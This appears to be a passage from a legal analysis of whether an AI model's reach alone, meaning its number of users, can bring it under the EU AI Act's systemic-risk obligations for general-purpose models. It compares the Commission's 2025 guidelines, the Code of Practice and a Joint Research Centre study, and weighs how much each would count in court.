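The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reach a similar result for providers that contest the compute presumption. In paragraph 34, the Commission accepts that a provider can do this by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to such capabilities.

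Paragraph 35 lists the evidence, which does not include user numbers. Providers should submit the model's actual or expected capabilities, for example benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises them to add other information that bears on capabilities, such as the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools.

Paragraph 34 also contains no exception for popular models, so it is the clearest official support for applying the specificity condition regardless of a model's reach.

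The support is incomplete because the Commission has left itself room to designate a model for its reach. It notes that accepting a provider's arguments does not prevent it from designating the same model later under Annex XIII. In paragraph 45, it also repeats the unclear words "capabilities or an impact" without explaining them.

That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 34, where the Commission bases its reasoning on the definition of systemic risk, so the same reasoning applies to designation. If the Commission tried to designate a provider on user numbers alone, the provider could cite paragraph 34 in its defence.

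Limiting a model's reach is unlikely to help a provider much either. The Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to exclude a model with high-impact capabilities, because in its view the risks still exist and need managing. If a company released a frontier model only to a few hundred vetted customers to prevent misuse, the Commission would probably treat the restriction as a safety measure.

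### No known revision in 2026

The rules that the guidelines and the Code depend on became enforceable in August 2026, but neither text is known to have been revised. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the official download page, lists no revised version of the guidelines. However, the only date on the page is 18 July 2025, so the guidelines may have been revised since.

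Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates, 28 April and 18 July 2026, for guidelines on general-purpose models. The content it describes matches the 2025 text, including the threshold of 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model. The July date may have the wrong year. The April date could refer to formal adoption, since the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explained that the Commission would adopt the draft once translations were available. Neither explanation is certain, but the dates are poor evidence of new rules on reach.

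The Code also remains in use. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the Code's commitment about who manages systemic risk within a company. A month later, Uuk reports, civil society groups were calling for full enforcement of the Code, which they would be unlikely to do if it had lapsed.

### What weight the three documents would have

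The table compares the documents on the two meanings of "reach alone": reach without high-impact capabilities, and reach without harm to a listed interest.

| | Joint Research Centre study | Code of Practice | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of reach | One criterion among others, perhaps from millions of users | Contributing characteristic and possible source of risk | Not among the evidence for contesting classification |
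| Reach without high-impact capabilities | Can create risks, but the study does not address the specificity condition | Not enough | Not enough under paragraph 34; possibly enough for designation |
| Reach without a listed harm | Not tested | Outside the five types of risk | Not addressed |
| Legal status | External advice | Voluntary rulebook | Not binding on providers; basis for enforcement |

The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission would also be a party to any dispute about designation, so a court would have little reason to accept its reading merely because the guidelines already contained it. The guidelines may be more useful against the Commission, because if it designated a less capable model because of its reach, it would have to explain why the reasoning in paragraph 34 no longer applied.

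A provider might also claim that the guidelines gave it a legitimate expectation, as the Romanian companies had in *On Air Media*. That claim would be hard to establish, because the Commission reserves the right to assess each case individually and explicitly mentions later designation. The guidelines would be more useful as evidence against negligence if the provider contested a fine.

The Code would carry less weight on the meaning of Article 3(65). Independent experts rather than legislators wrote it, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. A court might still consider it as an example of how specialists turned the definition into a working procedure. They treated market impact as essential and reach as optional, which fits a definition in which reach is only one possible cause of that impact.

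The Joint Research Centre study would be least persuasive on legal questions, because it does not address the condition that poses the biggest problem for its proposal. It could be more useful on factual questions, because its method would help the Commission show how many people a risk might affect, if the Commission had already identified that risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

Courts may not consider these arguments soon. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. In such discussions, a provider first has to deal with the Commission's own reading, which for now starts from capabilities.
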